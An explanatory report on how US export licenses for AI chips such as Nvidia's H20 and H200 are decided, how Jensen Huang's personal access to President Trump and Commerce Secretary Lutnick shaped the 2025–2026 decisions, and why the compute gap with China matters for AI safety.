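# Chip Executives and Heads of State: How Personal Access Shapes Decisions on AI Computing Power

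## How is a decision to export AI chips supposed to be made?

Companies in the United States need a government permit, called an export license, to sell advanced AI chips to buyers in China and a number of other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, grants or refuses the license. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy can review each application and object. In 2025 and 2026, though, a few people shaped several of the largest decisions on AI chips in direct talks, chiefly the head of the chip company Nvidia, the president and the commerce secretary. Whether they broke any rule depends on what the procedure requires of them, which is less than a newcomer might expect.

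### The chips, the companies and the people

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models. Most of that work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and an AI chip does thousands of multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. It also needs very fast memory so that it doesn't sit idle waiting for data. Developers link tens of thousands of these chips in data centers, and the computing power this gives them is usually called "compute". The chips are dual-use goods, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Hardware that trains a chatbot can also help an army sort surveillance images.

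Few companies can supply advanced AI chips. Nvidia, in California, designs most of those on the open market. A new design costs billions of dollars, and programmers have written software for Nvidia's CUDA system since 2007, so switching to a rival means redoing a lot of work. AMD is Nvidia's main American competitor, while Google and Amazon design chips mostly for their own data centers. Nearly all the leading designers depend on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. The Nvidia products that matter most here are, from weakest to strongest, the H20 (which Nvidia made less powerful for the Chinese market to stay within earlier American limits), the H200 and the Blackwell family. AMD's MI308 is roughly comparable to the H20. Because there are so few sellers, rules about AI chips often mainly affect Nvidia's sales.

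Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia and led it for more than thirty years. He had resigned by mid-November 2026, when *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* (Combs, 2026) reported President Donald Trump's view that a push for Huang's return "isn't a bad idea". Trump holds the legal power over exports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, a former Wall Street executive, oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). He was still in office on December 2, 2026, when *Nvidia chip sales to China put commerce secretary under Senate scrutiny* (ABC15, 2026) described the questions awaiting him in the Senate. Jeffrey Kessler, as under secretary for industry and security, headed BIS when it opened the way for H200 sales to China in January 2026. In late 2024, Trump chose David Sacks, a venture capitalist, as White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

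### When a sale needs a license

The controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). In the act's statement of policy, Congress called for limits on exports that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential and harm American security. It also told the government to use controls only after full consideration of their effect on the American economy, so both sides of the debate over AI chips can cite the statute. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out this policy through the Export Administration Regulations, which specify the goods that need a license for each destination.

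The list of restricted destinations for AI chips changed again in November 2026. A client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and other groups of countries that BIS treats as a concern. BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, which is the unauthorized transfer of a controlled chip, or of its use, to a buyer or country. Qualifying American-owned customers in those five countries are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. The new rule also covers data centers that rent out "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, because a Chinese developer can use a chip in Malaysia without taking delivery of it.

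### One application from filing to decision

Suppose Nvidia wants to sell several thousand H200s to a cloud company in Shanghai. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*, the part of the regulations that covers applications, sets out the next steps. Most of them come from Executive Order 12981, published in the Federal Register as *Administration of Export Controls* (1995), with which President Bill Clinton set up the present system of interagency review.

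Nvidia submits an application, and the review period begins when BIS registers it in its electronic system. BIS has nine days to check that the application is complete and that Nvidia has classified the chip correctly. It may decide the simplest cases itself. Otherwise it sends the application to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State at the same time. Defense looks mainly at national security and regional stability, Energy at nuclear proliferation, and State at a wide range of concerns that includes human rights. BIS must also consider how reliable each party to the sale is and review any available intelligence.

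Each department then has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. Recommending denial takes more work than recommending approval, because the official must give reasons and cite both the statute and the regulation that support them. Part 750 requires no such statement for a recommendation to approve. A department that misses the deadline counts as having no objection, so the applicant benefits when a department is short-staffed or distracted.

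If the departments agree, the matter ends there. If they do not, it climbs a ladder of committees.

| Stage | Who decides | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Review by departments | State, Defense and Energy each make a recommendation | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | The chair, alone | 14 | 53 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote of officials at assistant secretary level | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide | 69 |
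| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote of cabinet secretaries | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide | 85 |
| President | The president | 5 to appeal | 90 |

The Operating Committee consists of working-level officials from the same departments. Its chair, appointed by the commerce secretary, normally decides after hearing the other members, without a vote. ECRA allows majority votes there on a few subjects, including "emerging or foundational technology", but does not name AI chips. A department that disagrees has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, and a Senate-confirmed official must make the appeal. A department that disagrees with that committee's decision can appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, but only with a letter from its head. The commerce secretary chairs the board, and the secretaries of commerce, state, defense and energy each have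 one vote. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of intelligence attend without voting. Any department head who loses at the board may write to the president.

The stages add up to 90 days, which is also the executive order's limit for deciding a case or referring it to the president. Neither text sets a deadline for the president. Cases can take much longer because the clock stops for events such as a check on the buyer, a request for assurances from a foreign government, or a delay to which the applicant agrees. An opinion article by Imran Khalid, *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), cites an August 2026 survey in which members of the US-China Business Council, a trade association, complained of long waits. Of the firms with products held up in review, 82 percent said a Chinese or other non-American supplier stood ready to take the order. These companies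 have an interest in faster licenses, and the survey covered many kinds of goods, so it is weak evidence about AI chips in particular, but it does explain why an executive might look for a quicker way.

Nvidia's part in this process is small. It can argue for the sale in person at an open session of the Operating Committee, in front of the officials who oppose it. If BIS intends to refuse, it must write to the company within five days, giving its reasons and any changes that would lead it to reconsider. The company has 20 days to respond and, if the refusal becomes final, 45 days to appeal. None of these steps takes the company to the cabinet or the president. Officials decide whether a case moves to a higher level. A dissenting department can appeal, and the commerce secretary can call a meeting of the Export Administration Review Board to consider an application.

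### Presumption of denial and case-by-case review

The regulations give reviewers a licensing policy for each kind of item and destination, and two of these policies matter for AI chips. Under a "presumption of denial", officials deny the license unless the applicant can show why the sale deserves an exception. Under "case-by-case review", they weigh the particular chip, buyer and use without a default answer.

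The policy shifts the burden of persuasion, though it does not grant or refuse a license by itself. Under a presumption of denial, a Defense Department official who opposes a sale can cite the presumption as the regulatory basis for objecting. Once BIS changes the policy to case-by-case review, the same official has 30 days to make an argument about the specific buyer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the rule of January 2026, made that change for exports of the H200 and equivalent or weaker chips to China and Macau. The chips must already be on sale in the United States. The bureau also announced with the rule that the Chinese purchaser must have compliance procedures that include screening its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States must test the product. As the law firm Covington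 & Burling pointed out in *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), applications to send the same chips to China directly from a third country, such as Taiwan, or to transfer them between holders inside China, still face a presumption of denial.

### Rules, licenses and the Entity List

News reports tend to use "ban" and "approval" for several different legal acts. A rule changes the regulations for everyone. A license permits one exporter to send specified goods to named parties for a stated use, and it can carry conditions. BIS may revoke a license without notice, and a license is void from the start if the applicant lied to obtain it. When BIS changed its policy on the H200 by rule, it had not yet permitted any sales of the chip.

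The Entity List names foreign companies and other bodies to which nobody may send controlled goods without a license. ECRA requires the commerce secretary to keep a list of foreign persons who threaten national security or foreign policy, and the Entity List is the best known of the lists kept for this purpose. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury decides who goes on it. A majority can add a company, but removing one through the ordinary procedure takes a unanimous vote.

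Under ECRA, BIS may also notify a single company by letter that a particular export now requires a license. The public may learn of the requirement only if the company discloses it. The restriction on the H20 in April 2025 began this way.

### What the president and the commerce secretary may decide alone

For the most part, the committees and deadlines are arrangements that the president has made for the executive branch and can change. Under ECRA, the president "shall control" exports, and the commerce secretary acts on the president's behalf. In the passage on how the system should run, the U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls* mentions Executive Order 12981 only in a "sense of Congress", an opinion without legal force, that licensing "should be consistent" with the order. The binding text requires only that other agencies take part in licensing decisions "as appropriate". Clinton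 also wrote into the order that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

A president who hears a chief executive's case over dinner and then tells the commerce secretary to approve the sale is acting unusually but probably lawfully. No department is likely to appeal, because the president would decide the final appeal. If every department recommends approval because the White House has made its wishes known, the appeals process is never used, and the file looks as if everyone agreed.

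The secretary has considerable freedom, though less than the president. Lutnick appoints the chair of the Operating Committee and can bring an application before the Export Administration Review Board without waiting for a department to appeal. Under ECRA's list of the secretary's powers in the U.S. Code, he can also create exceptions to license requirements, attach conditions, and suspend or revoke licenses. He must do so "in consultation with" the other departments, but doesn't need their consent. New rules can add to these powers. Wang (2026) reported in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* that the November 2026 rule gives Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers warrant more safeguards. The secretary cannot properly overrule another department on a license and stop it from making a timely appeal.

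Authority can also shift from the secretary to others in the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated in its press release on the same rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Neither has a vote at any level of the licensing process. ECRA allows the president to rely on the heads of other agencies "as appropriate" and does not reserve drafting for BIS, though it is odd for an agency to announce that others wrote its rule.

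Some legal limits on these decisions are firm. The administrative provisions in the U.S. Code require the president to notify one committee in each chamber of Congress, with an explanation, before amending the regulations. The same provisions exempt BIS from the usual duty to invite public comment before it makes a rule, and they bar most review by the courts. The government may not charge a fee for a license. ECRA also limits the use of its powers to the purposes Congress set out, but those include foreign policy and the health of American industry, so a president who wants to trade chips for something else has plenty of room to argue that the trade serves one of them. Bribery is a crime whichever procedure officials follow. An irregular decision that breaks none of these limits may still be a bad one, but the complaint against it is then more about judgment or fairness than about law.

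### Personal access and the ordinary channels

Personal access here means the ability to put one's case directly to a head of state or government, or to a minister who speaks for one, outside the agency process. It is legal, and having it does not prove that it changed anything. In the licensing process, a company has no formal way to escalate its case to higher officials, and it may argue in person only at a session where its opponents are present. An executive with personal access can go straight to the top, and the officials who would have objected may not be in the room.

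Registered lobbying is better documented. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, companies that employ lobbyists file quarterly reports on what they spent, which issues they raised and which agencies they contacted. But the law does not count people as lobbyists if they spend less than a fifth of their working time for the client on lobbying, and few chief executives spend that much. Huang could therefore meet the president repeatedly without registering, although Nvidia's hired lobbyists had to register to meet much less senior officials.

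Anyone can submit public comments, including the company's critics, and agencies normally publish them. Comments on export rules come late, since BIS can put a rule into force before reading them. The November 2026 rule took effect four days after BIS released it.

Technical advisory committees are the official way for industry to tell BIS what a chip can do or what foreign rivals already sell. ECRA directs the commerce secretary to appoint them under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires published notice of meetings and public access unless the subject is secret. The committees advise on the technology but do not make decisions. *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, June 2026) describes a proposal in Congress that would have BIS form such committees as part of a wider reform of licensing.

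These channels seem to be narrowing. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), a November 2026 analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, described a Commerce Department that was focusing on enforcement and engaging less with industry. This leaves small exporters with fewer people to ask and increases the advantage of companies whose chief executives can telephone the president.

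## Why do these decisions matter for AI safety?

An AI developer uses compute to train new models, to run finished ones for users (inference), and to run experiments that show which training methods work. The experiments can take the largest share. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, noted that OpenAI used most of its compute for research in 2024. A developer with more chips can try more ideas and serve more customers, then spend the revenue on more chips. A large chip sale to China therefore affects Chinese developers' research and revenue as well as their next model.

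Safety depends most on who builds the most capable models and how closely others follow. Suppose a company trains the first model that can break into well-defended networks on its own. Until a rival catches up, the company can test the model, fix the problems it finds and warn the people who run those networks. If the nearest rival is three months behind, a six-week test uses up half the lead.

An American lead over China in AI improves safety only if somebody uses it for safety work. In August 2026 David Sacks opposed any agency that would test models before release, calling it "a DMV for AI". In a post quoted in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he wrote that it would "handicap the U.S. relative to China". That objection weakens as the American lead grows, so chip controls could make safety rules easier to accept. But nothing obliges American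 companies to use a longer lead for testing, and controls on China don't stop them from racing one another.

### How far Chinese models trail

On December 3, 2026, the best downloadable Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public American models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the gap from the day a proprietary model first reached Kimi's score on a common performance index. The gap was 64 days on November 4, when Moonshot released the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. American labs may have stronger unreleased models.

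Other measurements give a longer gap. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, in April and put it about eight months behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and models, found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October figure of six to seven months for cyberattack skills. Stanford's AI Index put the gap in test performance at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026), but that figure can't be converted into months.

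A gap this small suggests that compute is not the only thing that matters. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. One possible explanation for the small gap is that following takes fewer resources than leading, since the follower knows what works. Chinese companies also rent compute abroad. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distillation, meaning that it trained its model on the output of Anthropic's. If these explanations are right, compute still matters, but more chips would not shorten the gap proportionally.

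### Military use and cyberattacks

An army can benefit from AI chips without owning any. In *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cite a study of companies that had won several AI contracts from the Chinese military. Nearly three-quarters were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that scholars have also found dozens of Chinese military tenders for tools built on DeepSeek's models. The military wants AI for surveillance, battlefield decisions and deepfakes, among other things. Once a chip is in China, the seller can do little to check who uses it, especially if the user rents it over the internet.

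The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct. British and American government testers had Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, but it finished the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies to small, poorly protected organizations. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

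Once people have downloaded a model, chip controls can still delay its successor and limit how many copies run at once inside China, but they can't recall the model itself.

### Compute with and without the H200

Two groups have estimated how much the H200 would add to China's supply. Epoch AI has since estimated how much compute Nvidia and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, each produce. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published its estimates in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* in December 2025, just before news broke that the administration would allow the sales.

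| Source | Without H200 sales | With H200 sales |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, December 2025 | US gets 21 to 49 times as much AI compute made in 2026 as China | 1.2 to 6.7 times, with no limit on quantity |
| CNAS, January 2026 | China makes the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026 | Up to 890,000 more under the January rule |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Huawei makes the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, Nvidia 23 million | No estimate |

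The ranges from the Institute for Progress are wide partly because Blackwell chips can calculate with very short, four-bit numbers and the H200 cannot. If American developers learn to use that feature at scale, their lead grows. The no-sales figure assumes no smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI compute.

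CNAS reached 890,000 by estimating how many H200s and comparable AMD chips American customers had bought and halving the total, since the rule caps Chinese purchases at 50 percent of American ones. Its forecast of Chinese production now looks low. Epoch AI's later figure for Huawei alone is more than twice as high, though it includes chips made with memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, so the two sets of figures are comparable. Sales at the cap would more than triple China's new supply for the year by CNAS's numbers and roughly double it by Epoch AI's, but they would equal only about 4 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output.

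Actual sales were far smaller. H200 shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter that ended on July 26, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Because of Chinese restrictions, Nvidia sold fewer chips than its licenses allowed. In November the company announced that it was no longer shipping the H200 to China.

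### One training run, worked through

Suppose Chinese developers had 580,000 H200s, about two-thirds of CNAS's figure for the cap, and wanted to train a model using 5×10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications).

American export rules rate a chip by its "total processing performance", which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200's rating is 15,840, according to *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*. Dividing by 16 bits, a common length in training, gives 990 trillion operations per second, or roughly 10¹⁵. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so we assume they achieve 40 percent of that speed.

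- 580,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2.32×10²⁰ operations per second
- 5×10²⁶ ÷ 2.32×10²⁰ = about 2.16 million seconds, or 25 days

The calculation assumes that all the chips work as one machine. CNAS's figures imply that 580,000 H200s would exceed the capacity of the world's largest data center at the end of 2025 by about 30 percent, but competing Chinese companies would divide them up. The 25-day estimate also excludes the experiments before a big run, hardware failures, and the further training that turns a raw model into a useful product. Developers would also need enough electricity and good data. Better methods could produce a stronger model from the same number of operations. The estimate may be too long because it assumes training with 16-bit numbers. The Institute for Progress bases its training comparisons on eight-bit numbers, which the H200 processes about twice as fast. A developer using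 them could finish in under two weeks at the same utilization.

With 100,000 H200s, the same run would take about 145 days. China already has enough chips for that, if Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is roughly right. The extra chips would let Chinese developers finish sooner, attempt more runs and still have capacity left for customers.

### The argument for selling

Jensen Huang's argument is about who supplies Chinese developers in the long run. In prepared remarks to House investigators on December 1, 2026, he said a ban would leave Huawei with a protected home market in which to grow. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," he said, as EconoTimes reported. If Chinese programmers keep writing for Nvidia's software, Huawei has a harder time winning them over and less revenue to spend on better chips. Sacks made a similar case from inside the White House.

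Some evidence supports this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* records that Huawei overtook Nvidia, at least on paper, as the main source of AI compute in China after the United States tightened controls on the H20. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, reported in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that Chinese chips were already running popular models and starting to train them. Software written for Huawei's chips could remain in use even if American policy later changes.

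The weak point in Huang's argument is the claim that American sales would slow Huawei down. Huawei's main problem in 2026 is a shortage of fast memory, so losing some customers to Nvidia would not reduce its output much. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. In 2025 Huang said that China was "right behind us", but *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) disputed this. Beijing also protects Huawei whatever Washington does. CNAS cited reports that Chinese customs officials had told agents the H200 could not enter, and that the government had told technology companies not to buy it "unless necessary". Huang's argument is stronger for the 2030s, when Huawei may have enough memory and software habits may matter more.

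### The argument against selling

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei flatly opposes selling advanced AI chips to China. "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," he said of the H200 in a January interview, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). The comparison is a stretch, since chips have many peaceful uses, but it follows from what he expects AI to become. Analytics India Magazine reported that he asked an audience to imagine "100 million people smarter than any Nobel Prize winner" in data centers under one country's control. On that view, keeping Chinese customers loyal to American suppliers isn't worth the risk.

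The more ordinary argument is that Chinese developers lack chips more than anything else. Chinese AI companies have said so, according to CNAS, and Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* found that authoritative Chinese commentary openly admits the shortage. In December 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping the American lead. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that officials across the political spectrum have since called for stricter controls.

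A single sale of a fixed size also matters less each year, because new AI computing capacity worldwide doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. CNAS accepted that the American lead would widen if exports stayed fixed, but it expected that chipmakers would push to export more advanced chips next.

The two sides are closer in principle than they sound, and they disagree over how large America's lead should be. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. A lead of either 1.2 times or 49 times would satisfy that condition.

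### Commercial interests

Nvidia wants the Chinese market, which Huang valued at $50 billion in 2025. The H200 brought in little revenue, so the company is mostly interested in future sales. The US government also has a stake because it charges 25 percent on the H200s that pass through the United States on their way to China.

Anthropic competes with Chinese developers that charge less. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Kimi costs half as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5. Selling China fewer chips would hold back these rivals and might leave more for American buyers, because the H200 and Blackwell use the same scarce memory and factory capacity. In a July statement published by Anthropic, Amodei opposed a ban on open-weight models. He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this "has never been my goal". He also has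 a reason to keep quiet about chips, since Nvidia is a major investor in his company, as Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) pointed out.

### Chips as a bargaining tool

Both sides say their policy would give Washington leverage over Beijing, which could matter if the two governments ever negotiate limits on AI. Chips are a natural subject for such talks because large training runs need many of them and few companies make them. China also has more to lose from a break in supply. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor shocks as the United States.

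Huang's side argues that selling chips gives the United States leverage, because a country that runs its AI on American chips needs replacements and upgrades that Washington can threaten to withhold. That threat weakens as Huawei improves, and CNAS suspected that Beijing was keeping open the option of cutting off American chips once it no longer needed them. Opponents would rather hold the chips back until China offers something, because the United States can't take back delivered chips even if it revokes the license. But they may wait a long time, and China can use the delay to build up its own industry. Trump announced that he would allow the H200 sales in exchange for a quarter of the revenue.

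## How was the ban on the H20 chip reversed?

In April 2025 the Trump administration required Nvidia to get a license to sell the H20 to China. In July it promised to grant licenses, and in August it issued the first ones. Jensen Huang met President Trump shortly before both the promise and the first licenses, though he has said that he didn't change the president's mind.

The evidence is stronger for some steps than others. In the table, "documented" means a company filing or announcement, or a named official's public statement, supports the step. "Reported" means journalists stated it as fact, and "anonymous" means they relied on unnamed sources. Sworn evidence came only in December 2026, when House investigators questioned Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter.

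| Date in 2025 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | Officials have a restriction on the H20 ready | Anonymous |
| April 4 | Huang attends a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club | Reported |
| April 9 | NPR reports that the restriction is on hold | Anonymous |
| April 9 | The government tells Nvidia that the H20 needs a license | Documented |
| April 14 | The government tells Nvidia that the requirement is indefinite | Documented |
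| Days before July 14 | Huang meets Trump | Reported |
| July 14 | Nvidia announces that it will get licenses | Documented |
| August | Huang meets Trump again, and the first licenses follow | Anonymous |
| August | Nvidia and AMD agree to give up 15 percent of their revenue from these sales | Reported, but Teter's sworn account differs |

### April: the dinner and the license requirement

In early 2025 the H20 was the most powerful AI chip that American companies could legally sell to China. Its fast memory makes it good at inference, and DeepSeek, whose chatbot surprised the American industry that January, had used some H20s. In February Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, jointly called for controls on the chip. Chinese companies stocked up before the ban, and Quartz's *Jensen Huang walked into the White House* puts their reported orders at up to $16 billion.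 Nvidia recorded $4.6 billion in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in late April, so it delivered far less than was ordered.

The best-known account of what happened next is NPR's April 9 report, *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (Feng and Allyn, 2025). Feng and Allyn wrote that officials had worked on the restriction for months and could have imposed it that week, but the White House put the plan on hold after Huang attended the dinner, which cost $1 million a head. Two anonymous sources described the hold, and one said it came after Nvidia promised new investments in American AI data centers. The reporters could not establish whether Huang had spoken to Trump at the dinner. A third source attributed earlier delays to a staff shortage at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which had lost senior staff.

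But the government did impose the restriction. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* reports Nvidia's April 15 announcement. The government had told the company on April 9, the day NPR published the story, that the H20 needed a license, and on April 14 that the requirement would last indefinitely.

NPR's sources may have been right about a pause that ended within days, or other officials may have gone ahead with the ban without telling them. The sources may also have meant that a general rule was paused, while the government chose to notify Nvidia directly. Any reprieve that began with the $1 million dinner lasted five days at most, so the dinner did not save the H20 in April, contrary to the popular story.

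Most news reports called the measure a ban. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025), for example, reported that the administration had "barred" Nvidia from selling the chip in China. Nvidia could still apply for licenses, but nobody outside the government knew whether it would grant any. The administration also restricted AMD's MI308, citing national security for both chips. The concern had some basis. According to Fidelity's report, a policy group claimed that Tencent, a Chinese internet company, had put H20s in a facility for training a large model, which the group thought very likely broke existing limits on chips for Chinese supercomputers.

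Nvidia expected a charge of $5.5 billion, mainly for H20 inventory it could no longer sell. The actual charge was $1 billion lower because the company reused some of the materials. Nvidia also expected to lose $8 billion in sales in the following quarter. These losses gave Huang a strong reason to keep asking for the ban to be reversed.

### July and August: the promise and the licenses

On July 14, Nvidia wrote on its blog that the government "has assured Nvidia that licenses will be granted". *Nvidia gets $5.5 billion carve-out from Trump to sell AI chips* (Kurtenbach, 2025) reports that Huang, who was in Beijing for a trade fair, repeated the news on Chinese state television. A few days earlier, he had reportedly made his case to Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in person. According to Quartz, he argued that the United States can lead in AI only if its companies compete everywhere,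 including China.

Nvidia was still filing its applications when it received this assurance. Other departments could still object during interagency review, but they would have been opposing a promise the government had already made. AMD was more cautious, announcing that the Commerce Department was moving forward with its applications for the MI308 and that the company would resume shipments once it had the licenses.

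On July 15, two officials gave different reasons for the reversal. Lutnick told CNBC that it was linked to a trade agreement with China on rare earth magnets, which American manufacturers need, so on his account the chips were a concession. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, thought selling the H20 was good for the United States in itself. He told Bloomberg that it would help the country compete abroad, particularly with Huawei.

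Other events in the trade talks support Lutnick's explanation. Newsday (2025) reported that China said it was approving permits for magnet exports to the United States, and that Washington had lifted curbs on chip design software and jet engines. Chinese negotiators had also pushed for access to AI chips. Lutnick responded to the security concern that the administration had raised in April by saying that China would still not get "our best stuff". A week earlier, Warren and the Republican senator Jim Banks had warned Huang in a letter that free exports of AI hardware could speed up China's military modernization.

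Nvidia still had to wait several weeks for the licenses. StratNews Global's *US Clears Nvidia Chip Exports To China After CEO Meets Trump*, which draws on Reuters, reports that Huang met Trump at the White House on a Wednesday in August, according to two anonymous sources, and that the Commerce Department had started issuing licenses by that Friday. It was unclear how many licenses it issued, which Chinese companies could buy the chips, or how much the shipments were worth. Nvidia declined to comment.

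### How Huang got access to the president

Lutnick has talked openly about helping Huang reach the president. On the *All-In* podcast in January 2026, he called Huang "a national treasure" and recalled promising him "really easy access to the president". *How Lutnick Gave Nvidia’s CEO a Direct Line to Trump* (Moore, 2026) reports that since early 2025 Lutnick had helped Huang argue directly to Trump for looser export rules. CNN spoke to more than a dozen people in the administration and the technology industry to investigate the relationship. A Greek summary of its findings, *Το σκάνδαλο Nvidia φέρνει κρίση στην κυβέρνηση Τραμπ* (Σγούρδου, 2026), gives Lutnick a leading role in bringing the two men close. CNN relied largely on anonymous sources, but Lutnick's own words support the main point.

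Lutnick was an unusual person to help Nvidia's chief executive take his case to the president, because Lutnick's department includes BIS and he was responsible for judging Nvidia's applications. His help was legal, but BIS officials who doubted the sale would have had to raise their doubts with a secretary who had already promised to help Huang.

Nvidia's investments in the United States were something Trump could praise. In April 2025 the company announced that it would make AI chips in the country for the first time. It planned to use more than a million square feet to build and test Blackwell chips in Arizona and supercomputers in Texas. On April 30 Huang and Lutnick attended a White House event called "Investing in America", where Trump introduced Huang as a "smart cookie" who was helping to bring jobs to the country. The license requirement had been public for two weeks by then, and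 it stayed in place until the summer. The plans in Arizona and Texas are documented, but only NPR's one anonymous source connected an investment promise to a decision about the H20.

The three men remained close after the H20 decision. Huang was in China during Trump's visit in 2026. Nvidia gave $25 million toward Trump's new White House ballroom. Huang testified that the White House had asked for the company's support. He said he didn't know who had made the request, but that it wasn't Trump and, as far as he knew, it wasn't Lutnick. Huang resigned in November 2026, and Trump helped him get his job back 11 days later.

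Huang described his relationship with Trump under oath on December 1, 2026. *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony* (Mollman, 2026) reported that he named Trump and Lutnick as his two main contacts in the administration. He said he spoke with Trump a handful of times in a year, mostly by telephone, and met with Lutnick about as often. "Whenever he calls I'm at his service," he said of Trump. Other Nvidia employees usually attended the in-person meetings, but Huang generally went somewhere private to take Trump's calls.

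This leaves little record of what they said to each other. Huang testified that he routinely deletes text messages and could not recall whether he had deleted any from Trump or Lutnick. He rarely exchanged texts with the president and never emailed him. In nearly 12 hours of questioning, he said "I do not recall" 138 times (Ruwitch, 2026). Before he testified, the White House Counsel's Office emailed his lawyers to confirm that Trump did not plan to claim executive privilege, a president's right to keep some communications confidential, but it urged Huang to be "thoughtful" in what he disclosed. His lawyer told the committees that the office had not instructed him to withhold anything. The testimony is therefore good evidence of whom Huang talked to and how often, but much weaker evidence of what he asked for.

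### Huang's own account

From the start, Huang played down his part in the reversal. "I don't think I changed his mind," he told journalists in Beijing on July 16, 2025, according to AP's *Nvidia CEO downplays role in lifting US ban on chip sales* (2025). He said the decision was entirely up to the American and Chinese governments and their trade talks. He said his role was to give governments facts about their policies, including unintended consequences, and that anything further was "out of our control".

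This fits Lutnick's explanation that the H20 was part of a trade agreement, and Teter's sworn testimony is also consistent with it. Teter said that when Trump was considering extra charges on chip sales, Huang's role was to explain how they would affect the business.

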